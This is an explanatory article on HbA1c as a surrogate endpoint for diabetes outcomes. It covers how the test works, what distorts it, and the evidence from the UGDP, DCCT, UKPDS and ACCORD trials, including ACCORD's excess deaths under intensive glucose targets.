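# HbA1c and other glucose measures as proxies for patient outcomes in diabetes

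## What does HbA1c measure, and what is a surrogate endpoint?

Diabetes is a group of diseases in which the level of glucose, the sugar that blood carries as fuel, stays too high. Insulin, a hormone from the beta cells of the pancreas, normally lowers it by moving glucose into muscle and fat and by reducing how much the liver releases. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the beta cells, and patients must take insulin to survive. In type 2 diabetes, which is far more common, the body responds weakly to insulin, and the pancreas gradually loses the ability to make enough extra insulin to compensate. Treatment of type 2 usually starts with diet, exercise and tablets, and many patients later need insulin too.

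High glucose does most of its damage slowly. Microvascular complications are damage to the small vessels of the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and can lead to blindness, kidney failure or amputation. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) explains that these organs are vulnerable because their cells take up glucose without needing insulin, so glucose inside the cells rises when blood glucose does. Macrovascular complications are damage to large vessels, which can lead to heart attack and stroke. High glucose is only one cause of these, along with high cholesterol, high blood pressure and smoking.

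Treatment with insulin, or with some of the tablets that make the pancreas release more of it, can push glucose too low, which is called hypoglycemia. The American Diabetes Association counts readings below 70 mg/dL (milligrams per deciliter) as level 1 and readings below 54 as level 2. The brain depends on glucose, so a person whose glucose keeps falling becomes shaky, then confused, and may have a seizure or lose consciousness. Hypoglycemia is called severe when the person needs someone else's help.

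A doctor who adjusts treatment must therefore weigh a harm that takes years to appear against one that can occur the same day. Doctors can't wait ten years to learn whether a dose was right, so they guide treatment with a blood test, HbA1c. The usual goal for many adults is a value below 7%. It took large trials to investigate the separate question of whether patients whose HbA1c improves also live longer and keep their sight.

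### From glucose to a percentage

Hemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Glucose attaches to it without an enzyme, and more attaches when the blood contains more glucose. HbA1c is the percentage of hemoglobin with glucose attached in this way. The attachment lasts, for practical purposes, until the cell dies, so the lifespan of red cells sets the period the test covers. NGSP's *HbA1c and Estimated Average Glucose (eAG)*, from the American program that standardizes the test, puts that lifespan at about 120 days and describes HbA1c as a weighted average in which glucose levels from the last 30 days count much more than those from 90 to 120 days ago.

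HbA1c gives more weight to recent glucose because many of today's red cells did not exist when earlier glucose was in the blood. If every red cell lived exactly 120 days and the body made new ones at a steady rate, yesterday's glucose would have reached nearly all of today's cells, but glucose from 100 days ago could have reached only the sixth that already existed. The weight of each day would therefore fall in a straight line, from full weight today to zero at 120 days. The last 30 days would supply about 44% of the result, the 30 days before them 31%, and the oldest 30 days only 6%. Red cell lifespans vary, so these figures are approximate, but they explain why doctors say HbA1c reflects the past two to three months even though red cells live about four.

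The standard conversion from HbA1c to average glucose comes from *Translating the A1C assay into estimated average glucose values* (2008), the report of an international study called ADAG. The researchers followed 507 people (268 with type 1 diabetes, 159 with type 2 and 80 without diabetes) for three months. Each participant wore a glucose sensor for at least two days on four occasions and did seven fingerstick tests a day on at least three days a week, which gave about 2,700 readings per person. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

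average glucose (mg/dL) = 28.7 × HbA1c − 46.7

An HbA1c of 6.4% corresponds to an estimated average glucose of 137 mg/dL (28.7 × 6.4 − 46.7), and an HbA1c of 7.5% corresponds to about 169 mg/dL (28.7 × 7.5 − 46.7). Each additional percentage point of HbA1c adds 28.7 mg/dL to the estimate.

The line fits well, with an R² of 0.84, meaning that HbA1c accounts for 84% of the variation in average glucose between people. The remaining 16% matters a lot for an individual. The American Diabetes Association converts an HbA1c of 7% to an average glucose of 154 mg/dL, with a 95% range of 123 to 185. That margin of 31 mg/dL either way is about as large as the gap between the converted values for 6.4% and 7.5%, so two patients with those results could easily have the same average glucose. In a trial with thousands of patients in each group, such errors mostly cancel out, so the conversion is much safer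 for comparing groups than for judging one person.

The line also depends on how researchers measured glucose. NGSP gives an older equation, from a trial of type 1 diabetes called the DCCT, that converts an HbA1c of 7.5% to 190 mg/dL instead of 169, probably because it was based on seven fingersticks taken on a single day every three months. ADAG used an early model of sensor, and nobody knows exactly how well its line applies to current ones. Among the 19 Japanese patients in *Relationship of continuous glucose monitoring-related metrics with HbA1c and residual β-cell function*, an HbA1c of 7% corresponded to an average glucose of about 138 mg/dL. That is well inside the 95% range above, and 19 patients are too few to show that the line is wrong.

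### Two patients with the same HbA1c

An average doesn't show how much glucose varies around it. For example, two invented patients each repeat their own glucose pattern every day. Patient A spends eight hours at 130 mg/dL, eight at 154 and eight at 178. Patient B spends three hours at 50, nine at 110 and twelve at 213. Both average 154 mg/dL, so the formula gives both an HbA1c of 7.0%. Patient A never has hypoglycemia, but Patient B spends an eighth of every day below 54 mg/dL. The American Diabetes Association recommends spending less than 1% of the day, or about 14 minutes, below that level.

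If Patient B's three hours at 50 mg/dL were raised to a harmless 110 and nothing else changed, average glucose would rise to 161.5 mg/dL and HbA1c to about 7.3%, above the goal of 7%. The patient would be better off, but the test result would be worse, because hours of hypoglycemia lower HbA1c just as fewer hours of high glucose do.

Patients with low HbA1c have more hypoglycemia in some groups but not in others. *Analysis of real‐world capillary blood glucose data to help reduce HbA1c* covers 211,929 fingerstick readings from people with type 1 diabetes. Hypoglycemic readings made up 7.87% of the total in the quarter of patients with the lowest HbA1c and 4.56% in the quarter with the highest. But Ooi, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Low mean HbA1c does not increase all-cause and cardiovascular mortality*, found something close to the reverse among 47,145 patients at a Taiwanese hospital,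 nearly all with type 2 diabetes. Of patients with a mean HbA1c below 7%, 12 to 14% had a recorded low glucose reading at some point, against 21 to 26% of those between 7% and 9.9%. Insulin probably explains much of this, since doctors at the hospital prescribed more of it to patients at 8% and above. A patient who reaches 6.5% on four insulin injections a day has a much higher risk of hypoglycemia than one who reaches it on diet and a tablet that cannot cause hypoglycemia.

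### What else moves the number

According to *Could continuous subcutaneous glucose sensors (CGMS) be repurposed to diagnose diabetes*, HbA1c results once varied between laboratories by up to 20%, but standardization has reduced that variation to about 3.5%, or about a quarter of a percentage point at an HbA1c of 7%.

Biological differences between patients are harder to standardize. Anything that shortens the life of red cells gives glucose less time to attach. In the simple model above, cutting the lifespan from 120 days to 90 would lower HbA1c by a quarter, from 8% to 6%, with no change in glucose. Wu, Guan and Cai (2026), in *Glycemic assessment when hemoglobin A1c is unreliable*, review the conditions that distort HbA1c. Bleeding, transfusion and hemolysis (the early destruction of red cells) can make it falsely low, as hemodialysis does in many studies. Iron deficiency tends to raise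 it, and iron tablets can then lower it without an equivalent improvement in glucose. Wu and colleagues advise against a generic correction factor, because the size of the error depends on the patient, the treatment and its timing. The test is useless in sickle cell disease, because the patient has no normal adult hemoglobin to measure.

Some drugs have the same effect. *Common Pitfalls in the Interpretation of Endocrine Tests* lists the antibiotic dapsone among the causes of a falsely low HbA1c, so dapsone would look like a diabetes treatment if HbA1c were the only measure.

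In the Taiwanese cohort, these conditions were more common among people with very low HbA1c. Anemia affected 49% of those with a mean HbA1c below 6%, compared with 34% of those between 6.0% and 6.9%. For moderate to severe kidney disease, the figures were 46% and 37%. Some of the very low values may therefore reflect illness more than good glucose control.

The relationship between HbA1c and average glucose also differs between groups of people. *Racial Differences in the Relationship of Glucose Concentrations and Hemoglobin A1c Levels* (Bergenstal, Gal and colleagues, 2017) found that at the same average glucose, HbA1c was 0.4 percentage points higher in Black than in white participants (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6), or about 11 mg/dL by the ADAG formula. A larger study of sensor data from 1,454 people, summarized in Mass General's *Relationship Between Average Glucose Levels and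 HbA1c Differs by Race/Ethnicity*, found a gap of 0.2 to 0.6 points after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. ADAG had found no significant difference by race or ethnicity, but 83% of its participants were non-Hispanic white, so it had limited ability to detect one.

The cause of this gap is unsettled. Bergenstal's group found no such gap in glycated albumin, a blood protein that also picks up sugar, which suggests the cause is specific to hemoglobin or red cells. The larger study did find a gap in glycated albumin, which is evidence against that explanation. The American Diabetes Association recommends against using race to interpret HbA1c. It reasons that race is a poor guide to whatever genetic differences are involved, and that those differences probably affect a small minority in every group. That seems right for the individual patient, but two people who both reach an HbA1c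 of 7% may still have noticeably different glucose levels.

### Surrogates, outcomes and proxies

Patients don't care about HbA1c or glucose for its own sake, and medicine distinguishes such biomarkers from the outcomes that matter to patients. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), produced by the American drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, defines a biomarker as a characteristic measured as an indicator of a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. Blood pressure and HbA1c are both biomarkers. A clinical outcome, or patient outcome, describes how a person "feels, functions or survives", and the glossary says explicitly that a biomarker does not measure any of these.

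An endpoint is the precisely defined variable that a trial analyzes. Researchers use a surrogate endpoint in place of a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive because they expect it to predict benefit or harm. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A "candidate" surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but too little clinical data to be validated. A "validated" surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A company can win approval for a drug by showing an effect on a validated surrogate, without showing the benefit directly.

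The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) puts a reduction in HbA1c in the top grade, as a validated surrogate for microvascular complications. It does not list HbA1c as a validated surrogate for heart attack, stroke or death, although it does list blood pressure for all three. Because a surrogate stands in for a particular outcome, the claim that HbA1c is a validated surrogate is incomplete unless it names the outcome.

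The link between high HbA1c and worse outcomes isn't enough to make HbA1c a reliable surrogate, because a treatment can change the marker without changing the outcome, or while making the outcome worse in some other way. The same chapter gives the classic example. After a heart attack, patients with more than ten premature heartbeats an hour have a higher risk of sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials, such patients received drugs that greatly reduced the premature beats but markedly increased mortality. Statisticians have since developed formal tests of whether a surrogate can be trusted, which require much more than correlation.

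People who study optimization, including AI researchers, use the more general terms "proxy" and "true objective". The proxy is the quantity someone optimizes, and the true objective is what they chose it to stand for. When a doctor raises an insulin dose until HbA1c falls below 7%, HbA1c is the proxy and the patient's health is the true objective. "Surrogate" describes a measurement in a trial, while "proxy" also implies that someone is trying to change the measurement, which can break a relationship that held when people only observed it. The terms are also relative, since a fingerstick reading is a proxy for HbA1c, which is itself a proxy for healthy eyes and kidneys. Deciding where the chain ends requires an argument about what patients want.

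### Hazard ratios and the price of waiting

Trials that measure patient outcomes usually report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference, 0.80 means a 20% lower rate, and 1.22 means a 22% higher rate. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. (Strictly, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio.) If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the groups.

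In the Taiwanese cohort, among patients without anemia or serious kidney disease, those with a mean HbA1c below 6% died at 1.58 times the rate of those between 6.0% and 6.9%, after adjustment for age, sex and type of diabetes. The interval, 1.18 to 2.12, was entirely above 1. Further adjustment for medication, other illnesses and laboratory results lowered the ratio to 1.26, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.79. Ooi and colleagues conclude that underlying illness explains the excess deaths. They may well be right, but the second interval is compatible with a death rate anywhere from 11% lower to 79% higher, so the loss of statistical significance doesn't show that there was no effect. Randomized trials avoid much of this problem because assigning treatment by chance spreads illness evenly between the groups.

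A hazard ratio also doesn't measure how common the event is. If one patient in 100 dies each year, a ratio of 1.22 means one extra death for roughly every 450 patients treated for a year, compared with one for about every 4,500 if one patient in 1,000 dies each year.

Trials use surrogates mainly because the events they stand in for are rare. As a rough example, if a new drug lowers HbA1c by half a point more than the comparison treatment, and HbA1c varies between patients with a standard deviation of one point, a trial needs 2 × 7.84 × (1 ÷ 0.5)², or about 63, patients per group. The constant 7.84 corresponds to the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The trial would need 126 people in total and could last six months, which is long enough for the red cells to turn over.

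Now suppose that the trial has to show a 15% reduction in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, which occur in 2% of the comparison group each year. Its size depends on the number of events needed, which is 4 × 7.84 ÷ (ln 0.85)², or about 1,190. A little under 9% of participants will have an event over five years, so the trial needs roughly 13,400 people. That is about a hundred times as many patients and a thousand times as many patient-years.

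Real trials are about this size. *Surrogate markers are of no use in evaluating treatment in diabetes*, Bethel's debate slides against that motion, lists two trials of tighter glucose control, ACCORD with 10,251 participants and ADVANCE with 11,140, each with about five years of follow-up. Besides the cost, giving patients a placebo for years to count their complications would be unethical once effective drugs exist. The FDA approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

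## Why did doctors come to trust HbA1c?

Doctors lowered blood glucose for decades before anyone ran a trial long enough to show whether doing so prevented complications. Meinert's *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program* traces the first such trial to a question from an American congressman in the late 1950s. His daughter had just started treatment for type 2 diabetes with tolbutamide, a sulfonylurea (a class of tablets that make the pancreas release more insulin). He asked a specialist whether controlling her blood sugar would reduce the complications, and the specialist replied that no one knew, because nobody had done a trial.

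### An early warning

Starting in 1961, the University Group Diabetes Program (UGDP) enrolled 1,027 patients with type 2 diabetes at 12 clinics. All followed a diet, and the researchers randomly assigned them to placebo, a fixed dose of tolbutamide, a fixed dose of insulin, or insulin adjusted to keep glucose near normal. They later added a fifth treatment, the drug phenformin. HbA1c was not yet a routine test, so the researchers tracked glucose itself.

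By 1969, 26 of the 204 patients on tolbutamide had died of cardiovascular causes (12.7%), compared with 10 of about the same number on placebo (4.9%). The committee was split 13 to 12 in favor of stopping the drug at its first vote. It stopped tolbutamide, and two years later it stopped phenformin, whose group also had more deaths than the others. The American government eventually took phenformin off the market because it could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid.

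The insulin results received less attention, but they are better evidence about glucose control. Tolbutamide's effect on glucose faded during the trial, so the excess deaths among patients taking it may reflect the drug's effect on the heart. Only adjusted-dose insulin kept glucose down, and the patients who took it lived no longer than those on placebo.

Tolbutamide made up nearly half of American prescriptions for diabetes tablets at the time, and the trial's results caused a furious argument. The FDA proposed a warning on the label of every sulfonylurea. According to *Tattersall's Tales* (Tattersall, 2008), 40 leading diabetes specialists hired a lawyer to fight it. The warning finally appeared in 1984, after the dispute over the trial's raw data reached the Supreme Court.

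In *The Crux of the UGDP* (1980), Kilo, Miller and Williamson argued that the placebo patients had been lucky, which made every drug look dangerous by comparison. Only 3 of the 143 women on placebo had died of cardiovascular causes, against 7 of the 63 men, although women with diabetes usually die of these causes at least as often as men do. The placebo group's cardiovascular death rate more than doubled later in the trial, which fits their explanation. But tolbutamide also did badly against insulin, a comparison that doesn't involve the placebo group. Over the same period, 28 of the 414 patients in the two insulin groups (6.8%) died of cardiovascular causes, about half the tolbutamide rate.

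The critics had a better point about insulin, because only 26% of participants stayed on their assigned treatment throughout, and a trial can't show that a treatment is useless if most patients don't take it. Kilo and colleagues tried to correct for this by excluding patients who had changed treatment or missed a year of visits, along with those at high risk when they joined. About 70 patients remained in each group. Cardiovascular mortality was 4.4% with adjusted insulin and 16.9% with placebo, or roughly 3 deaths against 12. This is weak evidence, because people who keep taking a treatment differ from people who stop, and Kilo and colleagues chose the exclusions after seeing the data.

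Critics also pointed out that, by chance, more patients in the tolbutamide group had angina or an abnormal heart tracing at the start, and that one center had recruited from its cardiac clinic. An FDA audit found no major errors in the recorded causes of death. But 30 patients died in the tolbutamide group and about 20 in each of the other groups, a difference that chance could easily produce. The UGDP results were therefore a reasonable warning about tolbutamide but did not prove that it killed people.

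Many specialists concluded that the trial was at fault and kept their confidence in glucose control. In 1970 the American Diabetes Association accepted the findings and advised tablets only for patients who did poorly on diet and refused insulin. But in *The UGDP Controversy* (1979), the association opposed any restriction based on the trial. It also said it had become clearer that careful glucose control helped with microvascular problems, although no large randomized trial had yet shown this.

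### The DCCT and type 1 diabetes

The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, or DCCT, provided the missing evidence for type 1 diabetes. Nathan (2013), in *The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial/Epidemiology of Diabetes Interventions and Complications Study*, says it was designed to test the "glucose hypothesis", the idea that high glucose causes the complications of diabetes and that lowering it would prevent or delay them. When the trial began in 1983, ordinary treatment controlled glucose only loosely. Patients injected insulin once or twice a day and tested their urine for sugar. ADA Meeting News' *DCCT/EDIC proves to be the most impactful research in diabetes history* (2023) gives the usual goals as freedom from symptoms and an HbA1c below 15%.

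The trial enrolled 1,441 people aged 13 to 39 and followed them for an average of 6.5 years. About half had no retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels) and the rest had a mild form. The conventional group continued with one or two injections a day. The intensive group used an insulin pump or took at least three injections a day, measured their glucose often, and aimed for near-normal levels. Average HbA1c was 7.1% with intensive treatment and 9.1% with conventional treatment, according to *Practical steps to improving the management of type 1 diabetes*.

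The trial's main report, *The effect of intensive treatment of diabetes on the development and progression* (1993), describes benefits to the eyes, nerves and kidneys that were too large to be explained by chance. Intensive treatment reduced the risk of developing retinopathy by 76% (95% confidence interval 62 to 85%) among patients who began without it. Among those who already had it, intensive treatment reduced the risk of progression by 54% (39 to 66%). Nerve disease fell by 60% (38 to 74%). Albuminuria, the leakage of larger amounts of protein into the urine and a sign of kidney damage, fell by 54% (19 to 74%).

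Intensive treatment also increased the risk of severe hypoglycemia. *Risk of Severe Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes Over 30 Years* (Gubitosi-Klug, Braffett and colleagues, 2017) reports 61.2 severe episodes per 100 patient-years with intensive treatment and 18.7 with conventional treatment. The average patient on intensive treatment therefore had about one extra episode every two and a half years, or close to three over the whole trial. Mortality did not differ between the groups, but the participants were young and closely supervised.

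*Practical steps to improving the management of type 1 diabetes* reports that the difference in HbA1c between the groups accounted for more than 90% of the benefit. Once the researchers knew a patient's HbA1c, knowing the treatment group added little to their prediction of complications. This was partly because both groups took the same drug, insulin, so neither could benefit or suffer from an unrelated effect of a different drug. A surrogate is much less likely to predict the benefit this well when the drugs differ.

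The trial also relied partly on surrogates. A 25-year-old with early retinopathy can usually see well, and a patient with protein in the urine may be decades away from dialysis. NIDDK, the American government institute for diabetes and kidney research, notes that the participants were too young for the trial to examine actual kidney disease. Researchers needed longer follow-up to study that.

### Waiting for heart attacks

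When the DCCT ended in 1993, its researchers offered intensive treatment to everyone and kept following them in a study called EDIC. The difference in HbA1c between the groups soon narrowed, and *Vascular memory* reports that it was only 0.1 percentage points by the eleventh year. The original intensive group still had fewer complications. After an average of 22 years, they were about half as likely to have developed impaired kidney function, so the early difference in urine protein had led to a difference in real kidney disease.

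Too few patients had heart attacks or strokes during the DCCT to show whether intensive treatment affected the risk. By 2005, the original intensive group had 57% fewer nonfatal heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, counted together, and 42% fewer cardiovascular events of any kind. In that group, 31 of 711 patients had had a cardiovascular event, compared with 52 of 730 in the conventional group, a difference of about 3 patients per 100 over 17 years. *Intensive diabetes treatment and cardiovascular disease in patients with type 1 diabetes* (2005) links most of this benefit to the lower HbA1c during the trial.

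Death rates took even longer to diverge. *Physical and psychological long-term consequences of diabetes mellitus*, a German review, reports that they separated only after 15 years. At 27 years the hazard ratio for death was 0.67, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.99, which only just excludes 1. The review also lists cancer among the causes of death that were less common after intensive treatment. Nobody expected glucose control to prevent cancer deaths, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Still, the result is in the same direction as the kidney and heart results, and for type 1 diabetes the evidence for lowering HbA1c from about 9% to about 7% is very strong.

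### The UKPDS and type 2 diabetes

People with type 2 diabetes are usually older and heavier than the DCCT's patients and more likely to die of heart disease. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS) ran from 1977 to 1997. It enrolled 5,102 people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, and its main comparison covered 3,867 of them. The conventional group started with diet and received drugs only if their glucose rose very high. The intensive group took a sulfonylurea or insulin and aimed for a fasting glucose below 6.0 mmol/L (108 mg/dL).

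Over ten years, median HbA1c was 7.0% in the intensive group and 7.9% in the conventional group. *Comparative Effectiveness for Glycemic Control in Older Adults with Diabetes* reports that intensive treatment reduced microvascular complications by 25% (confidence interval 7 to 40%). Most of the difference was in laser treatment to protect the retina, an outcome that matters to patients but is less serious than blindness.

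NHS Scotland's *Intensive sulphonylurea with insulin to achieve fasting plasma glucose* reports the benefit as a number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive a treatment for one of them to avoid an event. Doctors had to treat 36 patients intensively for ten years to prevent a microvascular complication in one of them. The number was 20 for any diabetes-related event and 91 for diabetes-related death, but the figure for death deserves little weight because the difference in deaths could easily be due to chance.

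Severe hypoglycemia was far rarer than in the DCCT. Each year it affected 0.7% of the conventional group, 1.0 to 1.4% of patients on the two main sulfonylureas and 1.8% of those on insulin. At those rates, giving insulin to 36 patients for ten years would cause about four extra severe episodes. Whether avoiding one complication is worth four severe episodes and some weight gain depends on the patient and can't be determined from HbA1c.

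Heart attacks were 16% less common with intensive treatment, but the p-value was 0.052, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The researchers concluded that intensive treatment with these drugs reduced microvascular complications "but not macrovascular disease". It is fairer to say the trial left the question open, since its results were compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of more than a quarter. The trial also offered some reassurance after the UGDP, because none of the sulfonylureas it tested increased cardiovascular harm, although it did not test tolbutamide.

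The second comparison tested metformin, a tablet that mainly reduces how much glucose the liver releases, in overweight patients. Of 342 people on metformin, 50 (14.6%) died, compared with 89 of 411 (21.7%) on conventional treatment. This amounts to one death avoided for every 14 patients treated. Primary Care Notebook's *UKPDS* reports that metformin also caused less hypoglycemia and weight gain than insulin or sulfonylureas.

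Metformin's apparent benefit was hard to explain by its effect on HbA1c. The drug lowered HbA1c by 0.6 percentage points relative to conventional treatment, less than the 0.9 points in the main comparison, yet it seemed to prevent far more deaths. It had no clear effect on microvascular complications, the outcome that HbA1c predicts best. Metformin may help the heart in ways that have little to do with glucose. The comparison was also small, so chance may have exaggerated the effect.

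### The legacy effect

In 1997, the 3,277 surviving participants entered a follow-up study, and Diabetes on the Net reports that glucose control in the groups quickly became equal. Rury Holman, one of the study's leaders, told Medical Xpress (2024) that this happened because guidelines around the world had changed to recommend intensive control for everyone with type 2 diabetes, so the conventional group received it too. The researchers published results after ten more years, in 2008, and again in 2024, when their records extended up to 44 years from the first enrollment. The median patient was followed for 17.5 years.

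The table gives the reduction in risk compared with conventional treatment.

| Treatment and outcome | 1998 | 2008 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfonylurea or insulin: microvascular complications | 25% | 24% | 26% |
| Sulfonylurea or insulin: heart attack | 16% (p = 0.052) | 15% | 17% |
| Sulfonylurea or insulin: death from any cause | 6% (not significant) | 13% | 10% |
| Metformin: microvascular complications | 29% (not significant) | 16% (not significant) | no lasting benefit |
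| Metformin: heart attack | 39% | 33% | 31% |
| Metformin: death from any cause | 36% | 27% | 20% |

Researchers call this lasting benefit the legacy effect, or "metabolic memory" in the DCCT. The percentages cover all events since randomization, including those during the trial. For sulfonylureas and insulin, the overall reduction hardly changed after the trial. If the benefit had stopped when glucose levels converged, both groups would have had new complications at the same rate, and the reduction would have shrunk steadily toward zero. The reductions in heart attacks and deaths became statistically significant only after the trial, partly because more events provided more statistical power. *Forty-four Years of the UK Prospective Diabetes Study* still reports a 20% reduction in deaths in the metformin group, or 4.9 fewer deaths per 100 patients.

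Nobody is sure what causes the legacy effect. One explanation is that years of high glucose do permanent damage. A retina that was already scarred in 1997 was more likely to need laser treatment in 2005, even if the patient's glucose had been excellent in between. On this view, the effect comes from the conventional group's earlier poor control.

Commenting on the latest results, Soloway (2024) raises another possibility, that the groups may have continued to receive different treatment after the trial, which could explain some of the difference in outcomes. The follow-up could not keep treatment equal once the randomized phase was over. Two groups with the same average HbA1c can still be taking different drugs, and the metformin results suggest that the choice of drug matters. The legacy effect is probably real for microvascular disease, where the DCCT and the UKPDS agree, but its size for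 heart attacks and deaths is less certain.

If past high glucose has a lasting effect on risk, that also limits what a doctor can learn from a single HbA1c result. Two patients at 7% today would have different risks if one of them had spent the previous decade at 10%.

### A gradient between patients

Doctors also trusted HbA1c because of observational evidence. UKPDS researchers examined how complications varied with patients' average HbA1c over time, regardless of treatment group. Each percentage point lower was associated with about 14% fewer heart attacks and 14% fewer deaths. The reductions multiply, so patients at 7% would have about 26% fewer heart attacks than patients at 9% (1 − 0.86²). In the DCCT, microvascular complications also rose smoothly with HbA1c. It was natural to infer that doctors should lower HbA1c as far as possible.

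But a gradient across different patients doesn't show what would happen if treatment lowered a patient's HbA1c. Suppose, as an invented example, that HbA1c has no effect on heart attacks, and that the ten-year risk of one is 10% with mild diabetes and 20% with severe diabetes. Among 100 patients with low HbA1c, 80 have mild diabetes and 20 have severe diabetes, so 12 have heart attacks. Among 100 patients with high HbA1c, 20 have mild diabetes and 80 have severe diabetes, so 18 have heart attacks. The low-HbA1c group has a third fewer heart attacks, but using a drug to lower the other group's HbA1c to the same level would prevent none.

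Researchers can adjust for measured differences such as age, smoking and blood pressure, but not fully for how severe the disease is or how well patients look after themselves. The treatment used to lower HbA1c also matters, because each treatment has effects that HbA1c doesn't capture.

The trial's results provide a rough check on the gradient. In the main comparison, the gradient predicts about 13% fewer heart attacks from a 0.9-point difference in HbA1c. The trial recorded 16% fewer, which is close, though the margin of error was wide. For metformin, the gradient predicts about 9% fewer heart attacks, but the trial recorded 39% fewer. No one could have known in advance which treatment's effect the gradient would predict better.

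### What doctors knew by 2000

By 2000, randomized trials had shown that lowering HbA1c to about 7% reduced early damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves in type 1 diabetes, and reduced microvascular complications in newly diagnosed type 2. They had not shown that it prevented heart attacks or deaths. The exception was metformin, but its effect on HbA1c explained little of the benefit. The favorable cardiovascular results from EDIC and the UKPDS follow-up came later.

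Many doctors assumed more than the trials had shown. AAFP's *Intensive Treatment of Type 1 Diabetes Reduces Cardiac Events*, a summary of the EDIC results for family doctors, notes that nobody had shown the same cardiovascular benefit in type 2 diabetes, "although many patients and physicians believe otherwise". Doctors also extrapolated to lower targets and other patients. The intensive groups in both trials averaged about 7%, so neither trial could show whether 6% was better. Nor had either tested intensive control in people who had lived with type 2 diabetes for a decade and already had heart disease. Those patients had the most heart attacks to prevent but were the least able to withstand severe hypoglycemia. ACCORD later tested a target below 6% in patients like them.

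## What happened in the ACCORD trial, and what explains the deaths?

ACCORD (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) tested whether near-normal glucose prevents heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in people with type 2 diabetes at high risk of them. Its sponsor, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, stopped the intensive treatment in February 2008, 17 months early, because more patients had died in that group than in the comparison group. Hoogwerf (2008), who had led the trial's clinic in Cleveland, recalls in *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm* that doctors had widely expected a modest benefit or, at worst, none.

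### A target below 6%

*Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports on 10,251 volunteers at 77 clinics in the United States and Canada. Their average age was 62, their median HbA1c was 8.1%, and they had typically had diabetes for ten years. Of these volunteers, 35% had already had a cardiovascular event such as a heart attack or stroke. The others had signs of damage to the arteries, heart or kidneys, or at least two risk factors such as smoking and high blood pressure. The researchers excluded people with frequent or recent serious hypoglycemia, so the participants probably tolerated intensive treatment better than other patients with the same heart risk would have.

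Half of the participants, chosen at random, had an HbA1c target below 6.0%, a normal level for someone without diabetes. The other half had a target of 7.0 to 7.9%. Doctors could use any glucose-lowering drug on the market to reach either target. ACCORD therefore compared two strategies, each consisting of a target and everything doctors did to reach it, whereas both groups in the DCCT had taken the same drug, insulin.

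*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* (Shakiba, Nazemipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how doctors adjusted treatment in ACCORD's two groups. Patients in the intensive group started on at least two classes of drug. Doctors then increased treatment every month if HbA1c was still 6% or higher, or if more than half of fingerstick readings were above 100 mg/dL before meals or 140 mg/dL after them. In the standard group, doctors increased treatment only if HbA1c was 8% or higher, and reduced it if a patient had hypoglycemia and HbA1c stayed below 7%. A patient at 7.5% would therefore keep getting more treatment in the intensive group but stay on the same treatment in the standard group.

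HbA1c fell quickly, reaching a median of 6.7% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group within four months. From the end of the first year, the medians were 6.4% and 7.5%. Most patients in the intensive group never reached the target, and the middle half had values between 6.1% and 7.0%.

Lowering glucose that far took a lot of treatment. Doctors changed a drug or dose 4.4 times a year in the intensive group and twice a year in the standard group, and intensive patients used more drugs of every class. Wilson notes in *ACCORD* that almost half of the intensive group took three or more kinds of tablet, with or without insulin. Hoogwerf reports that 91.2% of the intensive group and 57.5% of the standard group took rosiglitazone, a tablet that makes the body more sensitive to insulin and that doctors already suspected of causing heart attacks.

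### More deaths, fewer heart attacks

A committee of ten independent experts reviewed the results about every six months. On January 8, 2008, it concluded that the extra deaths in the intensive group outweighed any potential benefit and recommended stopping the intensive treatment. By then, participants had been in the trial for an average of 3.5 years. The table shows how many in each group had each outcome.

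| Outcome | Intensive | Standard | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |
| Cardiovascular death | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.35 (1.04 to 1.76) |
| Nonfatal heart attack | 3.6% | 4.6% | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.92) |
| Nonfatal stroke | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.06 (0.75 to 1.50) |
| Nonfatal heart attack, nonfatal stroke or cardiovascular death | 6.9% | 7.2% | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) |

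Over 3.5 years, 257 of 5,128 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 of 5,123 in the standard group. These are rates of 14.3 and 11.3 deaths per 1,000 patient-years, or 3 more deaths in the intensive group for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. Hoogwerf expresses this difference as one extra death per 333 patients treated for one year, and Gerstein and colleagues as one per 95 treated for 3.5 years. The confidence interval is wide, and the true difference could range from almost no extra deaths to about 5 per 1,000 patient-years.

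In observational data from the UKPDS, an HbA1c one percentage point lower was associated with about 14% fewer deaths. At that rate, the 1.1-point gap between the ACCORD groups would have meant about 15% fewer deaths in the intensive group (1 − 0.86^1.1), or roughly 30. The intensive group instead had 54 more deaths than the standard group.

Of the 54 extra deaths, 41 were cardiovascular (135 against 94). Cancer deaths were almost equal, at 65 and 63. The intensive group had 15 more deaths from other known causes and 4 fewer from undetermined causes.

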